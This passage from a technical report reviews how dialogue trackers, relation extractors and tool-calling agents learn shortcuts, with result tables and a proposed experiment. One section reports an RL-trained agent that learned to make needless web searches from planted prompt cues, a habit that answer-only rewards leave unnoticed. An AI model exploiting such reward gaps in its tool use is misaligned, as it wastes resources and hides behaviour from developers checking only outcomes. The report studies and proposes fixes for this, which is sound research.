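Li and colleagues then added CoCo+ turns with rare combinations to the training data. TripPy's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the rewritten test and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the original test. More generated data helped further. Under TripPy's own scoring rules, adding eight generated copies of the training set raised accuracy on the original test from 55.0% to 60.5%.

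The new slot values in the training set were chosen not to overlap with those in the test set. The slot combinations did overlap, because both sets drew on the same list of rare pairs. The same model also wrote the sentences in both sets. After retraining, these combinations were no longer rare in the tracker's training data. The gain shows that TripPy can learn them from examples, but not that it would handle other combinations it hasn't seen.

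Lai and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training data. Their method, CUDA, generates text with a separately trained model and picks slots at random. It also includes turns in which the user accepts a suggestion or changes the subject. Each table cell gives accuracy on the original test set, then on CoCo+ with rare slot combinations.

| Extra training turns | TripPy | TRADE | SimpleTOD |
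|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 / 28.4 | 44.1 / 16.7 | 49.2 / 19.2 |
| New values only | 59.5 / 39.4 | 43.8 / 16.4 | 50.5 / 26.3 |
| CoCo | 60.5 / 56.5 | 43.5 / 18.0 | 50.3 / 30.6 |
| CUDA | 61.3 / 48.8 | 44.9 / 17.8 | 50.1 / 29.3 |

Training with new values alone raised TripPy's score on the rewritten test by 11 points, and training on CoCo's turns raised it by another 17. Some of those 17 points probably come from training on sentences produced by the same generator as the test. CUDA doesn't have that advantage but still beat new values alone by more than nine points, so training on varied slots and wording seems to help in itself.

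TRADE barely improved, perhaps because it is the only one of the three trackers without a pre-trained language model. CoCo's turns also lowered TRADE's score on the original test by half a point, whereas Li and colleagues had found that all three improved on that test.

These changes barely showed on the original test, where CoCo's turns raised TripPy's score by less than three points, compared with 28 on the rewritten test.

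### "Cambridge" as a default answer

A tracker can also learn to favour particular values, whatever other slots are present. In *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) found that "cambridge" is the destination in half of the dialogues about trains, although there are 13 possible destinations. In one conversation, SimpleTOD correctly recorded that the user wanted to travel on Wednesday, but it also added Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned.

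They measured how evenly a slot's values are spread with normalised entropy:

H = Σ rᵢ × log_R(1/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of value i, and R is the number of possible values. H is 0 if one value fills every case and 1 if all values are equally common. If Cambridge has half the cases and the other 12 destinations share the rest equally, H is 0.5 × log₁₃(2) + 0.5 × log₁₃(24) = 0.755. The measured H was 0.753. A tracker that always guesses the most common value can therefore be right half the time even when H looks fairly close to 1. For the number of people in a restaurant booking, H was 0.999, so guessing would help much less.

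Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test set with new ones from another dataset, a method also used to test relation extraction. The accuracy of a tracker built on BART fell from 56.0% to 27.0%. In one conversation about the "hotel kings cross", the tracker predicted "a and b guest house", which nobody had mentioned. Each turn kept the same slots, so new slot combinations can't have caused the drop. At 29 points, it is almost as large as TRADE's on CoCo+.

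Part of the drop on the test set by Qian and colleagues seems to come from replacement names that don't suit their slots, rather than from memorised names. *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data* (2022) points out that a street name may become a hotel and a restaurant may become a train stop. TripPy scored 55.3% on the original test set and 29.2% with these replacements. It scored 40.1% on another test set that replaced names more consistently, even though 84% of the values were new.

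Cho and colleagues tested memorisation more directly by scrambling the letters of names and checking whether each name a tracker gave appeared in the conversation. For a BART tracker, 94.8% of the names it gave were in the conversation on the original test, compared with 75.4% on the scrambled test. For TripPy, the figure was 100% on both tests.

### Trackers built on newer language models

Nobody seems to have published CoCo results for the language models that developers would use as trackers today. Recent tests change different parts of the conversation than CoCo does.

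Many newer trackers use a prompt that describes the slots instead of fine-tuning on MultiWOZ. They could still have seen the dataset during pretraining, but *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024) searched pretraining data and found fewer than 0.06% of the dataset's 71,522 labelled turns. Other models have different training data, so this doesn't rule out memorisation in general.

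In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) added a second user's remarks to MultiWOZ conversations without changing the correct answers. Averaged over five domains, joint goal accuracy fell from 57.8% to 54.3% for GPT-4o and from 62.1% to 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while three other models lost 1.1 to 2.3 points. These models are now several generations old. The drops are much smaller than those on CoCo, but this test is easier because it adds distractions without changing the slots or values.

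*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested eight open models on pairs of conversations based on MultiWOZ. Both conversations in a pair mention the same two values for a slot, and only a final cue determines which value is current. A model passes a pair if it chooses correctly in both conversations. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 2.7% of pairs, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed 72.1%. Random guessing would pass 25%, so the Qwen model must usually have given the same answer whatever the cue. Larger models did better, but the test only covers which value is current and includes no rare combinations of slots.

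*Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) used SpokenWOZ, a collection of spoken dialogues, to fine-tune trackers based on Google's Gemma 3, and tested them on SpokenWOZ and MultiWOZ.

| Model size (parameters) | SpokenWOZ | MultiWOZ | MultiWOZ, after adding its text to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.6% | 14.3% | 18.4% |
| 4 billion | 41.0% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
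| 12 billion | 42.6% | 16.6% | 23.5% |

Increasing model size from 4 to 12 billion parameters didn't help on MultiWOZ unless the training data included MultiWOZ text. The two datasets cover different cities, so unfamiliar names probably account for much of the gap. Differences in the recordings and in how people speak could also contribute. To find out whether these trackers depend on slot combinations, researchers would have to fine-tune one on MultiWOZ and test it on rare combinations of familiar values.

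## Language-model agents that pick tools from irrelevant cues

A language-model agent calls an outside tool, such as a web search or a calendar, by choosing a function and filling in its arguments, much as a joint classifier chooses an intent and finds the entities. An experiment from September 2026 shows that an agent can learn a shortcut in that choice, calling a tool because of an irrelevant phrase in the prompt rather than because the task needs it.

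### Function calls compared with intents and slots

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Function Calling*, treat a function's name as the equivalent of an intent and its parameter values as the equivalent of slot values. If a user says "delete my doctor appointment reminder for tomorrow morning at 8 AM", the correct call is:

delete_reminder(content = "doctor appointment", time = "2025-03-20 08:00:00")

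Dialogue state tracking can also be framed as function calling. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) represents each domain, such as hotels, as a function whose arguments are the domain's slots.

Peng and colleagues scored the same requests twice, once with intents and slots and once with functions. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B chose the right intent 96.0% of the time and the right function 97.6% of the time. It got 69.7% of requests entirely right with intents and slots, and 85.7% with functions. In one slot error, it wrote "start_time" instead of the correct label, "time". A function definition makes that mistake less likely because it lists the function's parameters.

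Language-model agents differ from joint intent and entity classifiers in several ways. The function definitions are in the prompt, so an agent can use a function it never saw in training. The argument values don't have to be words from the request. For example, an agent can turn "tomorrow morning at 8 AM" into a date and time. The definitions also give some of the pairings between functions and parameters, while a classifier has to learn similar pairings between intents and entities from examples. If only the play_game function has a game_name parameter, an agent that never fills in game_name for another function is following the software's rules.

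The agent also writes the function's name first and the arguments after it:

P(function, arguments | request) = P(function | request) × P(arguments | function, request)

In the joint BERT model, the tags depended only on the words, but an agent's arguments also depend on the function it chooses, so a wrong choice can make the arguments wrong too. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* by altering a model's internal state just before it wrote a call. When Gemma 3 4B was given "Translate hello to French" and steered towards the music tool, it called that tool with "hello" as the song. Supplying the wrong tool's name directly had a similar effect, so the name alone can change the arguments, although not every model adapted them.

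### A cue attached to one kind of question

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether an irrelevant cue can determine the choice of tool:

1. They took 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematical ones from DeepMath, which usually call for Python code.
2. They added a cue to every factual question and left the mathematical ones alone.
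3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each question, and an attempt scored 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely.
4. They tested the agent on mathematical questions, each with and without the cue, and compared how often it searched the web.

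Three cues suggested searching: a line giving the question's source as WEB_INDEX_742, the tag REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, which is a common format in search-based question answering. Each cue had its own training run, in which every question with the cue was factual, just as every NLU-Benchmark utterance with a game_name has the intent play_game.

The table shows search rates on mathematical questions. GSM8K, a set of word problems, was not part of the training data.

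| Cue | DeepMath, without → with cue | Rise in points | GSM8K, without → with cue | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX_742 | 2.7% → 22.6% | 19.9 | 0.9% → 40.1% | 39.2 |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 21.7 | 0.0% → 9.5% | 9.5 |
| REFERENCE | 1.8% → 9.5% | 7.7 | 1.2% → 21.3% | 20.1 |

The agent must have learned the link between the cues and searching from the cued questions, because the cues don't prompt searches by themselves. They raised the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and by at most 1.8 points in a model trained on the same questions without cues.

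### Code cues and swapped cues

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. During training, they added Python-related cues to the mathematical questions, then looked for needless Python calls on factual ones. The cues were the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script and the tag CODE. The largest rise in needless calls was 5.2 points, for the script line. A model trained without cues showed a rise of 4.1 points on the same test, so training with the cues added very little.

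Their explanation is that the agent had learned to search but had learned little about using Python. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. This explanation is plausible because GRPO does not favour Python, with or without a cue, if attempts that use it are no more successful than the rest.

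But the code cues might also have been weaker. To distinguish between the two explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, putting the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematical ones. The table gives the range of effects across three cues and two test sets.

| | Cue on factual questions: change in needless searches | Cue on mathematical questions: change in needless Python calls |
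|---|---|---|
| Search cues | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Code cues | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The shortcut was strong only when the agent had learned the tool well and the cue suited that tool. Code cues had little effect even on the factual questions, where the agent learned to search. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that the best predictor of which tool a model picks is how close the tool's description is in meaning to the request. This may explain why the cue has to suit the tool, since a mention of a web index may strengthen a tendency the model already has.

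The evidence on the effect of how well the agent learned each tool is less complete, because search was the only tool it learned well. Something else about searching could explain the difference between the columns. Training on easier mathematics, where Python quickly raises the score, would show whether code cues also become shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliable the answer-tag cue was. When all the cued training questions were factual, the cue raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The rise was 12.1 points when 90% were factual, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. The shortcut thus persisted even when one cued question in five was not factual. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run. In the two-task theorem, by contrast, the best predictor gives the other task's factor some weight unless the labels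 agree exactly half the time.

### Right answers after needless searches

On GSM8K, the WEB_INDEX_742 cue raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so a developer who checked only the final answers would hardly notice the extra searches.

Yang and colleagues write the chance of a right answer as a sum over the tools the agent might choose:

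P(right) = Σ P(tool) × P(right | tool)

Suppose an agent solves 84% of problems whether or not it searches first. Its accuracy is then the same if it searches on 1% of problems or on 40%, so a reward for right answers gives it no reason to stop searching. In this experiment, training was even less likely to correct the habit, because the cue never appeared on a mathematical question until the test.

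The shortcut may sometimes reduce accuracy. With the answer-tag cue, accuracy fell by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 on GSM8K. The formatting instruction probably caused part of the DeepMath drop, since a model trained without cues also lost 5.2 points there. However, that model lost nothing on GSM8K.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

To discourage needless calls, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each one. The judge saw the question, the tool and what the agent had typed into it, and decided whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call cost the agent half a point:

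total reward = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A right answer now scores 1 with no needless searches, 0.5 with one and 0 with two. After training with this penalty, none of the three cues raised searches on mathematical questions by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on questions with each cue was also higher with the penalty than without it on both test sets.

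However, Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects only on mathematics, where almost no searches are needed. An agent that had stopped searching would get the same result. Search rates and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

The judge's standard is also debatable. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity separately for each model, since a small model may have to look up a fact that a larger one can recall. A judge that applies the standard of a generally competent model could penalise a 7-billion-parameter agent for a search it needed.

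*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) independently finds that rewarding only the correctness of the final answer encourages needless tool calls. A more balanced reward cut these calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

### How far the experiment applies

The experiment used only 1,000 training questions, one 7-billion-parameter model, and one training run per cue, each of about two passes through the data. Yang and colleagues planted the cue in the prompt, so the agent never had to predict it, and they didn't score the arguments in its tool calls. In a joint classifier, the suspected shortcut runs through a second label that the model also has to predict. Their result is therefore closer to the planted quotation mark in the inference experiment by Du and colleagues than to the pairing of play_game with game_name.

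Irrelevant wording can also affect tool use when nobody has planted it in the training data. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) compared different wordings of the same prompt. On graph problems, the share of attempts in which Qwen2.5 72B called a tool differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. The difference disappeared when every wording ended in the same sentence instead of its own instruction about output format. The same change increased the difference for Qwen3 8B from 10 to 21 points, so format instructions don't explain every case. The comparison also doesn't show where the sensitivity comes from, which could be a correlation in the training data or a reasonable reading of the instruction.

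### Correlated rewards for names and arguments

Yang and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, but developers can also reward the parts of a call separately. An all-or-nothing reward gives a call with one wrong value the same score as a call to the wrong function. Peng and colleagues instead averaged separate scores for the function name, parameter names and values, which raised overall accuracy on their main test from 73.1% to 74.2%.

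Separate rewards tend to rise and fall together. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives up to 0.5 points for the function name, 1 for the parameter names and 1.5 for the values, with equal deductions when they are wrong, plus 1 point for correct format. Parameter names earn credit only if the function is right, and a value earns credit only if its parameter name is right. This correlation isn't spurious, because arguments for the wrong function are useless, but it affects how strongly each group of attempts changes the model.

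Ordinary GRPO adds up an attempt's rewards to get R, subtracts the group's average R̄ and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training encourages or discourages that attempt:

A = (R − R̄) / √Var(R), where Var(R) = Σ σₗ σₘ ρₗₘ

The sum runs over every pair of rewards l and m, including each reward with itself. σ is a reward's standard deviation within the group, and ρ is the correlation between two rewards. A reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum. In one illustration from the CorrGRPO paper, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but the third accounts for 91% of the total by itself. CorrGRPO drops the standard deviations and keeps the correlations:

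A = (R − R̄) / √(Σ ρₗₘ)

Rewards that are the same for every attempt cancel out. The table applies both formulas to three invented groups, each with four correctly formatted attempts at a call that needs two values.

| Group | Best attempt's advantage, GRPO | Best attempt's advantage, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One call fully right, one with a wrong value, one with two wrong values, one with the wrong function | 1.02 | 0.99 |
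| Right function in all four, both values right in two and wrong in two | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| Right function in all four, one wrong value in one attempt | 0.50 | 0.38 |

CorrGRPO gives more weight to the second group, where the attempts differ greatly in their values, and less to the third, where they hardly differ. It never changes the ranking of attempts within a group. Two attempts that make the same call get the same reward, even if one relied on an irrelevant cue, so CorrGRPO doesn't correct shortcuts.

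The researchers trained three models on RLLA-4K, a set of tool-calling requests, and also tested them on API-Bank, which was not in the training data. The arrows run from GRPO to CorrGRPO.

| Model | RLLA-4K, argument values | RLLA-4K, whole call right | API-Bank, whole call right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 → 82.1 | 63.4 → 67.6 | 53.3 → 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 → 73.7 | 57.7 → 59.2 | 61.3 → 65.3 |
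| Qwen3-8B | 72.5 → 76.4 | 62.0 → 63.4 | 57.0 → 59.2 |

Every score for whole calls improved, but only 71 of the RLLA-4K test requests needed a call. On those requests, the first model got three more calls right and the other two got one more each. Scores for choosing the right function fell slightly for two of the three models.

The gains may not come from the correlations either. In the second and third invented groups, only the value reward varies, so there is no correlation, and CorrGRPO only stops dividing by the standard deviation. Testing a version that divided every group by the same number would show how much of the improvement comes from that change. On tool calling, Hu, Jing and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary GRPO. The main alternative, *GDPO* (2026), scales each reward separately before adding them up and also did better than GRPO on tool calling.

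### Success when tools and requests change

Tool-calling agents that do very well on ordinary tests can do much worse when conditions change. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 48 tasks using simulated tools. Average success fell from 0.979 under normal conditions to 0.869 with light changes, 0.724 with medium ones and 0.491 with heavy ones. Averaged over all the changes, the best model scored 0.766 and the worst 0.664.

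Most of that gap isn't evidence of shortcuts in choosing tools:

| What changed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Names and descriptions of the tools | 0.918 |
| Wording of the user's request | 0.773 |
| Status and error messages while the tool runs | 0.688 |
| Results that the tool returns | 0.455 |

The largest drops came from problems that arise after the agent has chosen a tool. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. When the researchers removed the most evidence from a tool's results, a human checker could recover at least part of the answer in only 35% of cases.

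Changes to the user's request are more relevant because some add distracting details or a second goal. About 90% of the failures in this group began with the agent choosing the wrong tool. That resembles the effect of an irrelevant cue, but the group also includes vague and contradictory requests, which are harder for any agent.

Models also depend on tool names. When Zheng and colleagues put a readable name beside each altered one, GPT-5.4-mini completed all 30 tasks, up from 21. This dependence is a problem only when names are uninformative or misleading. Descriptions also matter for at least some models. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), replacing a tool's description hurt Hunyuan-3-High's performance more than any other change to its tools, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points.

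Training on varied interfaces can reduce this dependence. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) trained two small models on altered versions of the same tools and compared them with models trained with ToolRL, an existing method. Average accuracy on altered interfaces was 15.5 points higher for one model and 4.3 points higher for the other, and accuracy on the original interface was at least as good. The advantage came from kinds of alteration absent from training, while on the kind used in training the two methods differed by about a point or less.

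## How to test a joint classifier for this shortcut

To test whether a joint classifier relies on a pairing between an intent and an entity, a developer needs requests that contain one without the other. The model's mistakes on those requests can show whether it predicts the intent from the entity, the entity from the intent, or neither.

### Counting how often a cue misleads the model

The test starts with a two-by-two table. One side records whether a cue is present, the other whether the correct label is the one that usually goes with it. In the invented training set of 800 utterances from the first section, the counts for dates and calendar_set are:

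| | Correct intent is calendar_set | Correct intent is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Date mentioned | 90 | 360 |
| No date | 10 | 340 |

The shortcut "a date means calendar_set" gives the right answer for all 90 utterances in the top left cell, so they can't reveal whether a classifier relies on it. The shortcut fails on the 360 utterances in the top right cell, so those are the decisive test.

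*UNMASK* screens a cue by comparing how often the model wrongly predicts the associated label in the decisive cell with how often it predicts that label when the cue is absent. Suppose a model predicts calendar_set for 72 of the 360 utterances (20%) and for 17 of the 340 with neither a date nor that intent (5%). The overall rate is 89/700, or 0.127, and the test statistic is:

z = (0.20 − 0.05) / √(0.127 × 0.873 × (1/360 + 1/340)) = 6.0

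*UNMASK* requires a p-value below 0.01, which means a z above 2.33, so this cue would pass easily. The definition in *UNMASK* doesn't specify whether the comparison group excludes utterances whose correct label is the associated one. It should exclude them, because predicting calendar_set for a real calendar request isn't a mistake.

*UNMASK* runs this screen on the training data, where a model may have memorised some exceptions, so held-out examples would be a stricter test. Passing the screen doesn't prove that the cue caused the mistakes, since requests that mention dates may resemble calendar requests in other ways.

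### Removing the cue but keeping the label

*UNMASK* therefore follows the screen with counterfactual edits:

1. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same.
2. A short program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. A rejected rewrite goes back to GPT-4o with feedback.
3. The classifier processes both versions. The cue counts as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

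The researchers tested ten cues on BERT and RoBERTa models trained for natural language inference. All ten passed the screen on both models, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Here are five of them:

| Cue | Associated label | Average drop for BERT, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 11.1 | Both |
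| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 7.4 | Neither |

The models learned from the same data, so RoBERTa's results show that a correlation can be present in the training data without a model using it. The last cue is weaker evidence for this because only 27 pairs were usable, compared with 421 for negation. It had the strongest correlation of the ten cues, and removing it lowered BERT's probability about as much as removing negation did. *UNMASK* treats the cue as unused, although it estimates that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

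The edits confirmed none of the 13 cues tested on BERT models for film reviews. These cues were mostly words such as "superb" and "terrible". Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o could replace "superb" with other praise. The models didn't depend on those particular words, but they may still have depended on words of praise in general.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. The edits can still change other wording, and when an example contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together. The drop for one cue may therefore include the effect of another.

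Removing a cue is less informative for intents and entities. If a developer deletes "chess" from "play chess" and the probability of play_game falls, the model may be behaving sensibly, because naming a game is fair evidence that someone wants to play it. A harder test is a sentence that names a game for another reason.

### The decisive cell is empty

In the same invented training set, the table for game_name and play_game is:

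| | Correct intent is play_game | Correct intent is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Game named | 90 | 0 |
| No game named | 10 | 700 |

The screen can't calculate a rate when there are no utterances to count. Re-splitting the data won't help, because it only moves existing utterances between the training and test sets. The NLU-Benchmark has the same gap. A developer has to find the missing requests in users' logs or write them.

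The developer should first check the labels in the existing training data. If it contains "who invented chess?" with no entity marked, the annotators have taught the model to leave games unmarked in questions. If the model then misses "chess" in a similar test request, its output would be consistent with the training labels, and the developer would need to decide which label is right before calling it a mistake.

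*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) gives useful rules for writing such requests. The people revising the texts had to make each one fit a new label, keep it coherent and change no more than necessary. A language model could write the requests, but someone should check them, since CoCo's generator sometimes added slots that nobody had asked for.

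### Four requests and the mistakes to expect

These four invented requests fill all the cells. They are for a model that has learned buy_item from other purchases and "chess" from requests to play.

| | Game named | No game named |
|---|---|---|
| play_game | "I want to play chess tonight" | "I want to play something tonight" |
| buy_item | "I want to buy a chess set tonight" | "I want to buy a lamp tonight" |

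The intended rule gets both labels right in every cell. A shortcut can run in either direction, and each direction predicts different mistakes:

| Request | Correct labels | If the entity determines the intent | If the intent determines the entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess | play_game, game_name | Both right | Both right |
| Play something | play_game, no entity | May miss play_game | May mark "something" as a game |
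| Buy a chess set | buy_item, game_name | Predicts play_game | Misses the game |
| Buy a lamp | buy_item, no entity | Both right | Both right |

The request for a chess set is the most informative because the two directions of the shortcut produce opposite errors. A model that marks the game but predicts play_game is probably relying on the entity more than the verb. A model that predicts buy_item but misses the game has probably learned that purchase requests don't contain game entities. If a model gets both labels wrong, the request may be too unfamiliar.

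"Play something" is a weaker test for a model trained on the NLU-Benchmark, which has plenty of play_game requests that don't name a game.

Each cell needs many requests. With 200 requests in a cell, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The requests should use several games and phrasings, and every game should appear in the training data so that unfamiliar names don't cause mistakes.

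To test intents, a developer can compare how often the model predicts play_game for purchase requests that mention a game and for those that don't. To test entities, the developer can compare how many of the games the model finds in purchase requests and in requests to play. If it finds fewer in purchase requests, some of the drop could come from the new context alone. To estimate that part, the developer can put dates in requests with an intent that never appeared with dates in training. Dates occur with many other intents, so the model has less reason to tie them to one. If it still finds the dates but misses the games, the exclusive pairing of games with play_game in training is a more likely cause.

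These counts measure actual mistakes, unlike the spurious score that Hu and colleagues used.

### Replacing names in relation extraction

The closest published tests of whether a model guesses a sentence's label from its entities come from relation extraction. In this task, a model reads a sentence with two marked entities and predicts the relation between them, such as employer or place of birth.

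In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) changed the names in the test set of TACRED, a standard relation extraction dataset. They first removed sentences with wrongly marked entities. They then replaced personal names with random ones from a set of 902,007, and organisation names with random ones from a set of 24,933. They left the rest of each sentence unchanged, so the relation it expresses should also be unchanged.

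F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 for LUKE, which learns representations of entities as well as words, and from 74.6 to 49.3 for IRE, which adds entity types to the input. These are relative drops of 38% and 34%, although the paper reports 44% for LUKE.

Wang and colleagues searched for failures by replacing the names up to 200 times, stopping once the model gave a wrong answer. A model that fails on only 1% of random replacements has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting through 200 independent ones. The scores are therefore close to a worst case, and a user with an unfamiliar name would meet far fewer errors than the scores suggest.

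Later tests chose the new names differently. Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, took random names from sentences with other relations. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) picked names that gave little hint of the relation and kept the sentence natural. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, used Wikipedia names that didn't overlap with the training set. All four tests kept the entity types the same and included LUKE:

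| Test | New names | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random, replaced again after each right answer | 72.7 | 45.0 |
| He and colleagues | Chosen to give little hint of the relation | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| Nolano and colleagues | Random, from sentences with other relations | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| Mensah and colleagues | From Wikipedia, absent from training | 71.1 | 63.8 |

LUKE did worse every time, so it relied partly on names, but the drop ranged from 7 to 28 points. The size of such a drop depends heavily on how researchers choose the replacements, and also on the data. On financial texts, Mensah and colleagues found a drop of only 1.6 points.

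Relation extraction models that read whole documents show the same weakness. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, renamed over 92% of the entities in their test documents, and the best model's F1 fell from 79.3 to 57.0. The errors were mostly missed relations rather than false ones. Two large language models given examples in the prompt also did worse. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to newer models, using sentences that contain enough evidence to determine the label whatever the name. Test requests for a joint classifier should meet that condition too, as "buy a chess set" does.

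### Entity types tied to one relation

Replacing a name with another of the same type wouldn't break the pairing of game_name and play_game, because "play checkers" contains a game just as "play chess" does. *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the closest match to that pairing. Only one of TACRED's 41 relations, a person's religion, links a person to a religion, so a model could predict that relation from the two entity types alone.

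In one test, a RoBERTa-based model classified 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both a person and a religion. It predicted a person-religion relation in 8,156 of them, and 42 of a random sample of 100 of these predictions were wrong. The model rejected the other 62% of the sentences, so it didn't always follow the entity types, but it made many mistakes of the kind a type shortcut would cause.

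Rosenman and colleagues also built a challenge set of 3,000 sentences in which several entities could fit the relation. For example, a sentence might give Ed's birth year and then mention his father, John. A model that checks only for a birth, a person and a year will assign the year to John too. The RoBERTa model was right on 82.9% of pairs where the relation held and 65.3% of those where it didn't.

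Adding half of the challenge set to the training data raised the second kind of accuracy from 68.0% to 82.6% on the other half. The model's F1 on the ordinary TACRED test barely changed, from 71.3 to 70.8, so that test would not have shown the improvement.

Nolano and colleagues changed the entity types directly, producing sentences such as "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall". LUKE's F1 fell to 31.7, but this isn't clear evidence of a type shortcut because the models often predicted "no relation", the most common training label. The models' wrong predictions seldom fitted the new types, so Nolano and colleagues conclude that the models used names rather than types. The results don't establish this, because a model that requires both a suitable verb and suitable types would also predict "no relation" when they conflict.

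### Joint models that repeat a memorised relation

*Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (Taillé, Guigue and colleagues, 2021) compares jointly trained relation extraction models with a system that uses separate encoders. The test swaps the two names in sentences about killings and locations. For example, "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln" becomes "President Lincoln, who assassinated John Wilkes Booth". A model that relies on the sentence's wording should reverse the relation.

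SpERT and TABTO learn entities and relations jointly. PURE trains one encoder to find the entities and another to classify their relations. The table gives F1 for relations that describe killings. Its last column shows how often the models predicted the original relation, even though the new sentence no longer expressed it.

| Model | Original sentences | Swapped sentences | Original relation repeated |
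|---|---|---|---|
| SpERT, joint | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| TABTO, joint | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| PURE, separate encoders | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |

PURE had the lowest score on the original sentences and the highest on the swapped ones. This is consistent with joint training encouraging the shortcut, but the models differ in other ways. PURE marks the predicted entities in the text before classifying the relation, and Taillé and colleagues think its use of entity types explains the result. To isolate joint training, an experiment has to keep the architecture the same.

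### A proposed experiment

This report proposes the following design, which does not come from a published study. It varies only the training method and how strongly the intent and entity labels are paired, to explain gains like DIET's 3.5 points on entities.

1. **Requests.** Write requests with four intents (open, buy, rate and share) and four entity types (game, song, book and film), covering all 16 combinations. Most requests should make the type clear from the words, as in "buy the novel Dune". Some should leave it open.
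2. **Pairings.** Give each intent a partner type, such as game for "open". In the training sets, the partner appears in 25%, 60%, 90%, 98% or 100% of the intent's requests, and the other three types share the rest equally. At 25%, there is no pairing. Every training set has 4,000 requests, and each intent and type is equally common throughout.
3. **Models.** Train DIET on both tasks, on intents alone and on entities alone. All three versions use the same features and two transformer layers.
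4. **Repetition.** Train each version ten times at each strength, for 150 runs in total.
5. **Test.** Use new requests with all 16 combinations, and score partner pairings separately from the others.

The separate scores make it possible to calculate accuracy for any strength of pairing. If accuracy is A₁ on partner pairings and A₂ on the rest, then a test in which partners make up a share m has:

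accuracy = m × A₁ + (1 − m) × A₂

A model with 96% accuracy on partner pairings and 70% on the rest would score 93.4% overall when m, the share of partner pairings in the test set, is 0.9, but 76.5% when m is 0.25. The same weighted average works for entity recall, but not for F1.

The possible explanations predict different results for the joint model's entity recall, compared with the entity-only model's:

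| Source of the gain | No pairing in training | 90% pairing in training and test | Clear requests that break the 90% pairing |
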